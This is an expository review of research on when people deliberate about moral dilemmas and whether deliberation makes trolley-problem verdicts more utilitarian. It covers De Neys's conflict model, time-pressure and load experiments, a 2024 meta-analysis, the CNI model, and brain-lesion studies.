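- If she has been over the same dilemma many times and thinking would leave the chance at 50%, deliberation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3. She should answer now.

The conflict is equally strong in both cases, with U at its maximum in De Neys's original formula. The cases differ in whether thinking would help. The theory also allows for deliberation with hardly any conflict. If choosing well is worth 100 and thinking would raise the chance of doing so from 90% to 95%, the expected value rises from 90 to 93 after subtracting the same 2 for thinking.

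Estimating whether thought would help seems to require thought, which brings back the circularity De Neys wanted to avoid. In *When a thinker does not want to think*, Sirota (2023) suggests that people retrieve a value they have learned from similar tasks, or guess it from simple cues. The estimate would then take little effort, but it could be wrong, particularly for an unfamiliar moral problem.

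Sirota also describes experiments in which rewards and costs affected how long people spent correcting their initial reasoning errors, which in turn affected their accuracy. The problems had correct answers, and the experimenter provided the incentives. Someone deciding whether to push a hypothetical man gets nothing for choosing well, so laboratory studies may underestimate how much people would deliberate if lives really depended on their answer.

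To combine this with De Neys's model, Sirota proposes that expected benefits and costs shift the threshold. High stakes would make people keep thinking until very little uncertainty remained, and boredom would let them stop while still quite unsure. Sirota calls the demanding standard a high threshold, but it is a low one in De Neys's formula, where deliberation continues as long as uncertainty (U) exceeds the threshold. De Neys had similarly suggested that the cost of continuing might lower the uncertainty itself, though he has no settled view of how this works. Pennycook adds that people may consider the cost only after they have started deliberating.

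### How people stop without an answer

With a fixed threshold, a person who could never separate her two intuitions would deliberate forever. Ackerman and Morsanyi point to Ackerman's diminishing criterion model, which avoids this. In this model, people start with a target level of confidence, which falls as time passes. They also have a limit on how long they are willing to spend.

For example, suppose a woman initially wants to be 90% confident and lowers her target by 5 points a minute. Her confidence in refusing to push the man stays at 70% throughout, so she answers after four minutes, when the target has fallen to that level. If she were only 40% confident, she might reach her time limit first and say that she does not know.

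Participants in most studies of sacrificial dilemmas cannot skip a dilemma, so some of the slow answers may come from people who had run out of patience. The slow, conflicted skips that Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer recorded are what we would expect if people had looked for an answer and given up.

People can also stop deliberating because they have convinced themselves that their first answer is right. In *Individual differences and multi-step thinking*, Baron (2023) describes deliberation as a series of steps in which people look for possibilities, evidence or goals and then decide whether to go on. Some people dislike uncertainty, so they look only for support for their first answer until they feel sure of it. Baron cites an experiment by Shynkaruk and Thompson (2006) in which people judged 12 syllogisms within ten seconds and then again with time to think. Many became more confident after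 deliberating even though they kept a wrong answer.

This is a problem for any rule that stops deliberation when confidence is high. Baron contrasts such people with those who hold themselves to a standard of "actively open-minded thinking", which means not counting an answer as strong until they have also looked for alternatives and for evidence against it. Two people with equally strong initial intuitions could therefore deliberate for very different lengths of time.

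### Instructions, stakes and other people

Some triggers for deliberation come from outside the reasoner. De Neys gives the example of someone who hears that a new colleague is called Sue, expects a woman, and then learns from an office-mate that Sue is a man. The surprise makes her stop and think. Disagreement about a moral question could work in the same way. If a friend says that he would push the man, he supplies the competing answer, so intuition doesn't have to produce both. De Neys accepts that exclusivity is therefore no obstacle to this kind of trigger. The analogy is limited, however, because the office-mate presumably knows whether Sue is a man, while the friend has no such authority on whether to push the man off the footbridge.

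Experiments outside moral psychology provide better evidence about responsibility and personal stakes. Petty, Wegener and Briñol (2023) review them in *How research on persuasion can inform dual-process models of judgment*. People think more about a message when it is relevant to them or when they are responsible for the outcome of their judgment. To tell how much people are thinking, researchers can vary the quality and number of the arguments. People who think little find nine weak arguments more persuasive than three, apparently because they just count them, while people who think carefully find nine less persuasive because they notice more flaws.

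Moral psychologists could adapt this method by giving participants good or bad arguments for a sacrifice and making some of them explain their verdict to another person. If having to explain a verdict prompts deliberation, those participants' verdicts should depend more on the quality of the arguments. Longer response times would be weaker evidence, because participants might have spent the time rehearsing an explanation.

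Petty and colleagues also dispute De Neys's assumption that people always begin in an intuitive mode. Someone who already regards a judgment as important can start by thinking carefully, without first producing a quick answer and then correcting it. Before hearing any evidence, for instance, a juror already expects to deliberate. De Neys grants in his reply that deliberation can sometimes come first, but he rejects the idea that people deliberate all the time.

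Instructions can have a similar effect. Ackerman and Morsanyi cite studies in which telling people to reason logically affected their reasoning time or their answers. In *Deliberative control is more than just reactive*, Cho, Teoh and colleagues (2023) describe food-choice research in which instructions to focus on health made people process health information sooner. If telling people to consider the consequences of a sacrifice has a similar effect, it could change their first intuition, and an experimenter who saw more approvals might wrongly attribute the additional approvals to deliberation.

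De Neys agrees that his model needs to allow for external triggers of deliberation. He left them out because they don't raise the problem of circularity, and suggests that they might lower the threshold or change the strength of the intuitions. This partly answers Pennycook's objection that deliberation probably has several causes. Pennycook notes that a person facing a hopelessly complicated problem may be highly uncertain and not even try to solve it, and that people differ in how willing they are to think hard. De Neys can represent both as differences in the threshold or in how burdensome thinking is. But the more of these influences the model explains through the threshold, the less it predicts, unless researchers can measure the threshold separately from the deliberation it is supposed to explain.

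### Doing without a switch

Other critics doubt that deliberation is a separate process to switch on. In sequential sampling models, a person accumulates noisy evidence for each answer until the evidence for one of them reaches a boundary. A more cautious person has a higher boundary, so her answers are slower and depend more on the balance of the evidence and less on chance.

Suppose a woman thinks of considerations for and against pushing the man one at a time, and answers as soon as one side leads by a set number, called the boundary. If the boundary is two, a couple of thoughts about his death could be enough for her to refuse. If it is six, the same two thoughts would only give refusal an early lead, which thoughts about the five people she could save might reverse. The process is the same in both cases but takes longer with the higher boundary. Because she stops when she reaches the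 boundary, the model needs no separate rule for ending deliberation.

In *Learning how to reason and deciding when to decide*, Braem, Held and colleagues (2023) apply this idea to De Neys's proposal. They agree that people monitor uncertainty and respond to it, but think the response may simply be to raise the boundary. People could learn from experience how much more cautious to be at a given level of uncertainty. This account avoids circularity because it doesn't require comparing an intuitive answer with a deliberate one.

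Cho and colleagues add that a person's goals affect the competition between intuitions from the start. In their research on sharing money under time pressure, selfish people prioritized information about their own payoffs, which biased where they looked within the first few hundred milliseconds. The rules of the game also affected what people considered first. The order and strength of intuitions may therefore reflect control that was in place before any conflict arose, whereas in De Neys's model control starts only after the conflict.

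De Neys welcomes sequential sampling as a way to make his model more precise. He does not insist that intuition and deliberation differ in kind, but says that even a one-process theory must explain why a person who could answer now keeps thinking. A higher decision boundary could explain this, but on its own it only gives the person more time with the considerations already coming to mind. Deliberation can also introduce new ones, such as a doubt about whether the man's body would stop the trolley. Braem and colleagues allow for this because, in their account, uncertainty can redirect attention, bring back memories or lead people to split a problem into parts. With those additions, the two accounts would be hard to distinguish using response times alone.

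## What deliberation does to moral verdicts

The corrective model predicts that people with more chance to think will approve of more sacrifices, whatever starts their deliberation. Experimenters test this by randomly assigning people to think more or less, then comparing their verdicts. Random assignment matters because people who choose to think longer may differ from others in many ways, including how torn they feel.

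### Four ways to raise or lower deliberation

Experimenters mostly use four methods, and each can change more than deliberation:

| Method | What participants do | What else it may change |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | Judge dilemmas while remembering dots or digits | Willingness to make an effort, understanding of the story |
| Depletion | Do something tiring or stressful beforehand | Mood, stress, alertness |
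| Instruction or priming | Read a request to think carefully, or solve puzzles first | Guesses about what the experimenter wants |
| Time limits | Answer before a deadline, or only after a delay | Understanding of the story, stress |

Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bright mind, moral mind?* that a second task lowers people's motivation to deliberate as well as their ability. If the task changes a participant's verdict, the participant may have been unable to think it through or unmotivated to.

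Depletion experiments are even harder to interpret. One experiment tested 26 people after 53 hours without sleep, and others used social stress or a hard session on an exercise bike. These treatments affect people's emotions as well as their working memory. Psychologists also dispute whether milder tiring tasks reduce the capacity to think.

Participants told to think "carefully and logically" may guess that the experimenter wants the answer supported by arithmetic. Some researchers avoid explicit instructions by first giving people the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers that includes the bat-and-ball problem. They hope the puzzles will make people more reflective, but the puzzles might just make them think about numbers.

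Deadlines have to be short enough to prevent deliberation but long enough for people to understand the dilemma. Otherwise, the researcher either hasn't changed how people decide or is studying answers to a dilemma they haven't understood.

### Early support for the corrective model

Greene and his colleagues published the best-known load experiment in 2008. As Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) recount in *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, 82 people judged dilemmas with and without a digit-search task. The task slowed utilitarian responses by 0.75 seconds on average but did not slow deontological ones. It had no effect on how many utilitarian responses people gave, although the corrective model most directly predicts one. Another team repeated the experiment with 85 people and found no slowdown either.

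Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that deliberation changed some verdicts. They gave 67 people either a deadline or time to think, and told another 80 either to answer quickly or to deliberate. In both experiments, people in the quick condition gave fewer utilitarian responses to dilemmas like the footbridge case, where the harm is intended and involves personal force. Responses to other dilemmas did not differ between conditions. Greene's theory predicts this pattern.

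Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) gave the Cognitive Reflection Test to some participants before a set of moral dilemmas and to others afterwards. In a sample of about 90 people, those who took the test first gave responses that were 0.43 standard deviations more utilitarian, a difference that was only just statistically significant. A replication with 297 people found a small difference in the opposite direction, which may well have been due to chance.

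In *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, Cummins and Cummins (2012) tried to correct two weaknesses in Suter and Hertwig's work. Participants in that work might have used spare reading time to decide, and "yes" was always the utilitarian answer, so hurried people might have said "no" for reasons unrelated to morality. Cummins and Cummins therefore scrolled each dilemma up the screen with only two and a half lines visible. Some of the 189 students had unlimited time for the final question. The rest had about four seconds, then a warning and two more seconds.

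The deadline reduced approval of the sacrifice in the dilemmas that divided people most. But it also reduced approval in dilemmas where most people quickly favour the sacrifice and should have little to override. Approval hardly changed in dilemmas where most people reject the sacrifice, perhaps because it was already low.

The deadline also had a larger effect on the kind of dilemma where Greene's theory predicts a smaller one. Approval fell from 54% to 39% when harm was a side effect and involved no personal force, as in the lever case. It fell only from 43% to 36% when the harm was intended and required personal force.

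In a second experiment, 65 students answered within six seconds and then again without a time limit. Half had to say whether it was appropriate to *refuse* to act, which made "no" the utilitarian answer. On the most divisive dilemmas, second answers were more utilitarian, and Cummins and Cummins found no sign that this shift depended on the wording. But across all the dilemmas, the utilitarian share rose from 42% to 47% with the "refuse" wording and barely changed with the usual wording (46% to 45%). Some of the rise may have come from people working out what an awkwardly worded question meant.

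### Larger experiments

Tinghög and colleagues ran a much larger test with 1,102 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the rest had to wait 35 seconds before they could answer. Another 311 students in Sweden took part in a load experiment. The table gives the share of utilitarian responses:

| Dilemma | Deadline | Delay | Load | No or light load |
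|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever case | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge case | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Hospital fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, victim would otherwise live | not used | not used | 23% | 18% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Neither difference in the averages was statistically reliable. In the lever and footbridge cases, the deadline reliably increased utilitarian responses, contrary to the corrective model. In the fumes dilemma, load reduced them, as the model predicts.

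Guessing under pressure could explain the rise in approval in the footbridge case, but not in the lever case. Guesses pull any percentage towards 50%, so about 29% of people would have had to guess to raise approval in the footbridge case from 15% to 25%. The same amount of guessing in the lever case would have lowered approval from 59% to about 56%, but it rose to 66%.

The experiment's 35-second limit may still leave people plenty of time to read a short dilemma and think about it. Tinghög and colleagues checked that time pressure makes people more intuitive by having a separate group choose between two bowls of jellybeans, one with better odds and one with more winning beans. Under time pressure, 33.8% chose the bowl with more winning beans despite its worse odds, compared with 18.3% without time pressure. But the deadline in that task was seven seconds, so the result is weak evidence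 that a limit five times as long has the same effect.

The differences between conditions are small compared with the effects of other factors. Men gave 53.0% utilitarian responses and women 44.2%. When the researchers removed the detail that the lifeboat victim would die anyway, approval dropped from about 70% to about 20%, although different students judged the two versions.

Other experiments combined instructions with time limits. Gürçay and Baron (2017) told people to answer either reflectively or intuitively, and in their last study added a delay or a deadline. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo (2020) used both methods in four studies of personal dilemmas, with 2,264 people in total. *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures* (Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues, 2020) lists both papers among those that did not find the predicted pattern, along with the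 two-response studies by Bago and De Neys.

### What the pooled experiments show

A 2024 meta-analysis combined these experiments, covering 68 studies from 44 articles, with 14,003 participants. Its common measure is Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. A positive g means people gave more utilitarian responses when they had more opportunity or encouragement to deliberate.

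The average effect was g = 0.06, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). If half of people approved in a yes-or-no dilemma, an effect of this size would raise approval to 52% or 53%.

Even this average may be too high. Small studies vary widely by chance, so some should have produced clear results against the corrective model, but the meta-analysis contains hardly any. Researchers were probably less likely to publish them. The trim-and-fill method estimates the results of missing studies and adds them to the analysis. Adding 17 such studies changed the average to −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05). Another correction, PET-PEESE, uses the relation between studies' precision and their results to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. It gave −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02), which would mean that deliberation makes people *less* utilitarian. But PET-PEESE tends to over-correct,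 so it is safer to read this as further evidence that the average is near zero.

Greene has argued that only personal dilemmas that divide people are a fair test of his theory. The average for those was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14), which does not support the prediction either.

One subset of studies, those in which researchers confirmed that their method had worked, leans towards the corrective model, with an average of 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21). It is reasonable to give these studies the most weight, but their result did not differ reliably from that of the other studies. It is also one of about twenty subgroup averages, so a p-value of 0.039 is not very surprising. Many of the checks also compared only response times, and people told to take their time may have spent the extra seconds rereading rather than deliberating.

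The meta-analysis left out studies that asked people what they *would* do instead of what is right or acceptable. This excluded the first of the three 2017 studies by Białek and De Neys, in which load reduced utilitarian responses, but kept the other two, in which it did not. Load may affect what people say they would do more than what they judge to be right. The meta-analysis also left out four other articles that reported too little detail, none of which had found a significant effect.

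### What an average near zero allows

The results varied far more than chance alone would explain. Q, a statistic that measures this variation, was 433, but it should have been about 108 if every experiment had measured the same true effect. This suggests that roughly three quarters of the variation came from real differences between the experiments or their methods.

Deliberation could therefore have sizeable effects that cancel out. It might make people more utilitarian about some dilemmas and less so about others, and there is a hint of this in the mixed results within Tinghög's experiment. Or it might move people in both directions on the same dilemma. Suppose 100 people reconsider the footbridge case, and 10 switch from refusing to approving while another 10 switch the other way. A fifth of them have changed their minds, but the average is the same. Most of these experiments put different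 people in the quick and slow conditions, so they could not detect such changes.

The experiments might also have altered deliberation too little to show its effect. Cognitive load, such as the dot patterns that Białek and De Neys used, may leave people able to compare five lives with one. Experiments that failed to alter deliberation can't support the corrective model either, though for years its defenders cited some of them as evidence for it.

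There is strong evidence against the large, general shift towards utilitarian responses that these methods were supposed to produce. The evidence doesn't rule out a small shift, or larger ones under conditions nobody has yet identified.

### Separating consequences from norms and inaction

Counting approvals can also hide an effect, because it lumps together refusals made for different reasons. Process dissociation and the CNI model separate these reasons by adding more versions of each dilemma.

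Process dissociation compares standard dilemmas with no-conflict versions, in which the harm is not worth the benefit. (For example, torturing someone to stop a bomb becomes torturing someone to protect a bus stop from vandals.) It assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U, and that if she doesn't, she rejects the harm with probability D. In a standard dilemma she refuses only by the second route, whereas in a no-conflict version both routes lead to refusal:

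Refusals, standard = (1 − U)D

Refusals, no-conflict = U + (1 − U)D

The CNI model also uses dilemmas in which a norm requires someone to act. Suppose a participant answers as follows, with the last column for later use:

| What the norm requires | Which option has better consequences | How often she acts | How often she acts if only I rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not acting | Acting (standard dilemma) | 40% | 30% |
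| Not acting | Not acting (no-conflict version) | 20% | 10% |
| Acting | Acting | 80% | 70% |
| Acting | Not acting | 60% | 50% |

Process dissociation uses only the top two rows. She refuses 60% of standard dilemmas and 80% of no-conflict versions, so U is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and D is 0.6 / (1 − 0.2) = 0.75.

The CNI model uses all four rows:

- C, her sensitivity to consequences, is how much more often she acts when acting has better consequences: 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2.
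- N, her sensitivity to norms, is how much more often she acts when the norm requires it, as a share of the cases that consequences did not decide: (0.8 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5.
- That leaves (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.5) = 40% of cases in which neither consequences nor norms decide. She acts in half of these, since 20% of her answers favour acting even when both consequences and the norm oppose it. Her preference for inaction, I, is therefore 0.5.

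Real answers never fit this neatly, so researchers look for the values that fit a whole group's answers best.

D combines the effects of norms and a preference for inaction, which the CNI model separates. In the example, D is 0.75 because norms account for 0.5 and inaction for 0.25. Suppose a memory task raises I from 0.5 to 0.75 and changes nothing else. Approval in standard dilemmas then falls from 40% to 30% (last column of the table), as the corrective model predicts, although the participant cares as much about consequences as before.

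Gawronski and colleagues, who introduced the CNI model in 2017, found in two experiments with 194 people each that cognitive load raised the general preference for inaction. An earlier process-dissociation experiment by Conway and Gawronski, with 57 people, had instead found that load weakened the utilitarian inclination (U). In the 2024 meta-analysis, the average effect of deliberation on U across 12 studies was 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23), which is consistent with either no effect or a modest one in the direction Greene predicted.

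Baron and Goodwin (2021) object that the CNI model needs a substantial number of "perverse" answers, which go against both consequences and norms. In the worked example, I comes entirely from such answers, namely the 20% in favour of acting when neither consequences nor norms support it and the 20% against acting when both do. People may give these answers because they read the dilemma differently from the experimenter. Baron and Goodwin warn in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that if a manipulation changes how people interpret an ambiguous dilemma, the model can wrongly register a change in their sensitivity to norms or consequences. They also doubt that the model measures a preference for inaction well.

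### Thinking about reasons

In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski used the CNI model to compare the judgments of participants asked to think about reasons for their answers with those of participants asked to rely on their intuitions. The three experiments had 165, 249 and 503 participants, who each judged 48 dilemmas (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025, *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*).

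In dilemmas structured like the trolley cases, thinking about reasons did not detectably change how often people gave the utilitarian response. But it increased sensitivity to norms in all three experiments, and sensitivity to consequences in only one. The preference for inaction fell in the first experiment, rose in the second and did not reliably change in the third.

Norms can matter more without noticeably changing trolley verdicts. In the worked example, raising N from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers approval in standard dilemmas by only 4 points, which is easy to miss. The gap in approval between dilemmas where the norm requires acting and those where it forbids acting grows twice as much, from 40 points to 48.

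*Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, counts this finding among several that challenge Greene's theory. If refusals came from automatic emotion, asking people for reasons should not make them pay more attention to the norms behind those refusals.

But thinking about reasons isn't the same as deliberating more. In the third experiment, a group that reflected on their *intuitions* did not become more sensitive to norms, and differences in response time did not consistently explain the effect. Ng and colleagues did not control which reasons people considered. Participants may have favoured norms because "killing is wrong" is an easy reason to state and defend. If so, asking for reasons changed the result by changing what counted as a good answer.

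### People who reason more

Other studies compare people by how well they reason or how much they enjoy reasoning. They provide better evidence of a link between deliberation and utilitarian answers, but the evidence depends heavily on how researchers measure both.

Patil and colleagues first used the ordinary measure of utilitarian responses. They contacted 1,127 people who had judged dilemmas online in earlier years and gave them reasoning problems or questionnaires about thinking styles. Another 109 people took the Cognitive Reflection Test in a laboratory. Most of the correlations with utilitarian responses were positive, but the results were inconclusive overall.

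They then used process dissociation with about 2,100 people. Besides questionnaires and puzzles, some had done a learning task that distinguishes planning from habit. In one version, participants choose spaceships that take them to planets where aliens hand out treasure. After a good outcome, someone who relies on habit picks the same spaceship again, while someone who plans can work out that a different one leads to the same planet. People with higher scores for reasoning or planning tended to have a higher U, but D showed no overall relation to these scores. The result for D counts against the sceptical explanation that good reasoners approve of sacrifices because harm bothers them less.

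Bostyn and colleagues found almost no correlation between intelligence and a preference for utilitarian responses, with an average of −0.02 across three studies and 675 people in total. Their Bayesian analysis favoured no relation over a positive one by about 7 to 1. The first two studies measured intelligence with 45 logic problems and a 12-minute limit. The third used a ten-word vocabulary test, which is a rather limited measure.

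Bostyn and colleagues conclude that people's motivation to think matters, rather than their ability. This would reconcile some of the findings, because questionnaires about thinking styles measure motivation, while the Cognitive Reflection Test measures both motivation and ability. But they did not measure motivation in these studies, so their conclusion depends on comparing their null result with other researchers' positive ones. Some of those positive results are fragile. Paxton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 between reflection scores and utilitarian responses among 41 people, but three later samples of between 246 and 316 people gave correlations of 0.15, 0.00 and 0.08.

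### Why correlations and experiments can disagree

It could easily be true both that people who like to reason are somewhat more utilitarian and that making people reason for a minute does not make them more so.

Someone who enjoys arguments may have thought about trolley cases, charity or war for years before entering a laboratory. If that thinking strengthened her intuition in favour of saving more lives, a memory task will not remove that intuition. This explanation fits the hybrid model. It also means that deliberation could still have caused the correlation, but long before the experiment.

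Something else could also cause both. Patil and colleagues cite a study by Byrd and Conway in which people who did well on reflective arithmetic had stronger utilitarian inclinations, while people who did well on logic had stronger inclinations of both kinds. Being at ease with numbers might therefore explain part of the link. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their studies are correlational and cannot establish causation.

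Bostyn and colleagues suggest that motivated thinkers simply take longer, so their initial aversion to the harm has time to fade. If so, making everyone wait should have a similar effect. But in Tinghög's experiment, people who had to wait were less likely to approve of pushing the man than people who had to hurry, so the suggestion looks doubtful, at least for a wait of half a minute.

Experimenters also tend to assume that more deliberation means less reliance on intuition. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2026), in *The Decision Process Scale (DPS)*, asked people how they had reached particular decisions and found that reliance on intuition and reliance on deliberation varied independently. An instruction to think carefully may therefore add deliberation without weakening the intuition it was supposed to override. (Self-reports are an imperfect guide here. One of the scale's deliberation questions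 asks whether people considered the consequences, so deliberation and cost-benefit reasoning overlap by design.)

Cheung and colleagues also note that careful thought about consequences can count against the sacrifice. The man might not land on the track, his body might not stop the trolley, and killing him might weaken a useful norm. A participant who deliberates about these possibilities may refuse on utilitarian grounds, but an experimenter would record her answer as deontological.

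### Deliberation as justification

De Neys allows that people can deliberate to justify their first answer. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that moral reasoning usually serves this purpose, much as a lawyer builds a case for a client. He allowed exceptions, including people who override a weak intuition by reasoning.

His best-known evidence is moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgment even though they cannot give a reason for it. It usually involves taboo acts that harm nobody, such as incest with no bad consequences. Critics replied that participants do have a reason, namely that such acts are normally harmful. *Reasons or Rationalisations* tested that reply and found that few participants consistently stated the harm principle, endorsed it and applied it to other cases. Most participants therefore did not seem to have based their verdict on that principle.

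In the pooled experiments, giving people more time left the average verdict about where it was. We would expect this if deliberation mainly produced justifications, but the result is also consistent with many other explanations. The evidence for the justification account would be stronger if deliberation failed to remove influences that people themselves would consider irrelevant.

In 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether reflection makes moral judgments less sensitive to order and wording among professional philosophers, who should be good at reflecting. They varied the order in which people saw trolley cases, and whether another problem described the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. Order and wording affected the philosophers' judgments about as much as those of other academics, even though the philosophers presumably had plenty of arguments available. The effects were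 no smaller when people had to wait and were encouraged to reflect, or when philosophers claimed expertise on these issues. This is evidence that reflection often fails to correct a first answer, though it doesn't show what people were doing while they reflected.

People sometimes change their moral judgments. Rehren (2020) compared people's judgments of sacrificial dilemmas, and their answers to two moral questionnaires, at different times. When people answered differently later, they could not easily be described as having changed their minds for reasons. Some of the changes were probably noise, which is another reason not to attribute every difference between a first and a second answer to deliberation.

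Patil and colleagues cite their correlations as evidence against the idea that reasoning has no real influence on moral judgment. The correlations do count against the view that reasoning never matters. They fit less well with Haidt's comparison of reasoning to a lawyer, which implies that people should find arguments for refusals as readily as for approvals. But they don't show whether a particular person, on a particular occasion, reasoned her way to her verdict or found the reasons later.

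### Utilitarian judgments outside sacrificial dilemmas

Utilitarians accept killing one person to save five, and they also think people should help strangers as much as their own families, a view researchers call impartial beneficence. Capraro, Everett and Earp (2019) found that priming people to rely on intuition made them less favourable to harming some for the benefit of others, but not less favourable to impartial beneficence. If utilitarian judgment as a whole depended on deliberation, support for both should have fallen.

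Jaquet and Cova (2021) tested several other disagreements between utilitarians and deontologists in five studies. They asked whether harmless acts can be wrong, whether doing harm is worse than allowing it, how much people must do to help others, and what justifies punishment. They used cognitive load, deadlines, reasoning problems and direct instructions to change how much people deliberated.

They concluded that Greene's theory extends well to harmless violations and partly to duties to help, but did not claim similar support for the other topics. Some people apparently give up their verdict on a harmless violation when they think about it, even though Haidt used these cases to argue that people cling to verdicts they cannot defend. This may be because they can find little to say against a harmless act, whereas someone who refuses to push a man off a footbridge can usually give a reason.

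## Where the two answers come from, and whether the deliberated one is better

Two answers can come to mind equally fast and still have different sources. Greene took this position in 2023, after most of the response-time and load experiments had gone against his original theory. He accepts that neither answer reliably comes first, and that people need further processing to decide between them. But he still thinks that a feeling about the act leads people to refuse to push the man off the footbridge, and that an understanding of costs and benefits leads them to approve of pushing him.

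In one sense, Greene also still considers the refusal more intuitive. People react to whether a killing involves pushing someone or operating a lever, usually without realising it, and they find the difference hard to defend. A woman who approves because five lives outweigh one knows her reason, even if finding it took no effort. (A woman who refuses can usually give a reason too, such as that killing is wrong. She would have more trouble explaining why it didn't stop her from pulling the lever.)

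People who agree on the psychological question of whether the two answers have different sources can still disagree about whether either source deserves more trust, because that is partly a moral question.

### Valuing actions and valuing outcomes

Greene now describes the two sources in terms that Fiery Cushman took from research on reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. Model-free valuation attaches a value directly to an action, based on how that kind of action turned out before. Model-based valuation uses a mental model to predict each action's outcome and values the action accordingly.

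Suppose a girl sometimes pushes other children, and each time someone cries or scolds her. In a simple version of model-free learning, each episode changes the value of pushing like this:

V(new) = V(old) + α(r − V(old))

Here r is the reward or punishment and α is the speed of learning. If V starts at 0, α is 0.2 and r is −10 in each episode, the value of pushing falls to −2, then −3.6, then −4.88. When she stands on the footbridge years later, this stored value counts against pushing as soon as she thinks of pushing. The five people on the track don't affect the value, because they played no part in the episodes that produced it.

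Her model of the situation instead gives pushing the higher score. Pushing leads to one death and standing still to five, so if each death counts as −1, pushing scores −1 and standing still −5. The model gives the same scores in the lever case, but nobody has ever scolded her for pulling a lever, so pulling it has little negative stored value.

This distinction improves on "emotion versus reason", because both kinds of valuation require a person to value something. Greene acknowledges that someone has to care about the five for their deaths to count. It also makes it less surprising that people can give utilitarian answers quickly, since a model with two actions and two death tolls takes little time to consult.

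Greene cites Patil and colleagues in support. They found a link between planning and utilitarian inclinations, which fits the claim that approval comes from modelling outcomes but does little to show that refusal comes from stored values.

### Patients with brain damage

Greene's main evidence for separate sources comes from people with damage to particular parts of the brain. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex on 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's. In eight of the 21 personal scenarios, healthy people almost unanimously rejected the proposed action, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. They disagreed about the other 13, which Koenigs and colleagues called "high-conflict".

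Two later teams gave the same scenarios to other patients. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, which people need to remember events and imagine scenes. Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, studied people with a rare genetic disorder that had damaged the basolateral amygdala, which in rodents supports choices based on the value of outcomes.

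| Study | Damaged region | Patients | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koenigs and colleagues | Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | 6 | 12 healthy people, 12 with damage elsewhere | Odds of approval on high-conflict dilemmas 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients |
| McCormick and colleagues | Hippocampus | 5 | 11 healthy people | 33.8% approval on high-conflict dilemmas, against 65.0% |
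| Van Honk and colleagues | Basolateral amygdala | 5 | 11 healthy people | Approval of sacrifices lower by 61 percentage points |

The prefrontal patients had largely normal intelligence, but they showed little skin response to disturbing pictures, and a clinician rated five of the six as severely lacking in empathy, embarrassment and guilt. They answered impersonal dilemmas normally and rejected the proposed action in all eight one-sided personal dilemmas. Greene cites three further studies of prefrontal patients with similar results.

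Koenigs and colleagues suggest that these patients, lacking the usual emotional reaction, rely on explicit rules against harming people and for saving as many as possible. That would explain why they still refuse to abandon the baby, since no rule favours it. If so, a person can refuse because of a rule, with little feeling, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that traces refusals to emotion.

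It may also be too simple to say that these patients lack emotion. In an economic game, prefrontal patients were unusually likely to turn down money when the offer was unfair, which looks like too much emotion. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage dulls concern for others but leaves people quick to anger when provoked. The review *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* reports that such patients also judge attempted and accidental harms mostly by outcome and pay little attention to intent. They may therefore have trouble with anything that isn't directly presented to them, including feelings.

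The hippocampal patients showed the opposite pattern of approval. They said they went by gut feeling and rarely pictured the high-conflict scenes, whereas healthy people pictured them vividly and thought about future benefits. Someone who cannot imagine the five people surviving has less to weigh against her aversion to killing the one. The patients also had higher skin conductance, but they had it for every kind of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips, so it is weak evidence that a stronger reaction to the sacrifice itself caused the refusals.

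Other studies of the hippocampus have had conflicting results. *Moral judgment in episodic amnesia* (Craver, Keven and colleagues, 2016) found no general abnormality in patients' judgments, though a minority of the patients were much more utilitarian than usual, according to a summary by van Honk and colleagues. The same summary describes a 2021 study in which patients with damage to the hippocampus and amygdala on one side gave fewer utilitarian answers, while a patient with the same damage on both sides gave more.

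The amygdala results are the most dramatic. All 11 healthy people would pull the lever in the lever case, but none of the five patients would. Ten of the healthy people would sacrifice one person in a vaccine test to save millions, but again none of the patients would. When van Honk and colleagues interviewed them afterwards, the patients understood the harm their refusal would cause, but four of the five said that the sacrifice was too distressing or painful to make.

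Van Honk and colleagues conclude that the damage disables model-based valuation and leaves only the model-free kind. The lever case doesn't fully fit this conclusion. Pulling a lever has no history of punishment, so a person relying only on stored values should have little aversion to it. Perhaps the thought of the man's death upset the patients, but his death is an outcome, so they would have been responding to one outcome without weighing it against the other. Van Honk and colleagues also propose that the damage removes a brake on model-free reactions. That could make even a faint aversion decisive, though they did not measure this here.

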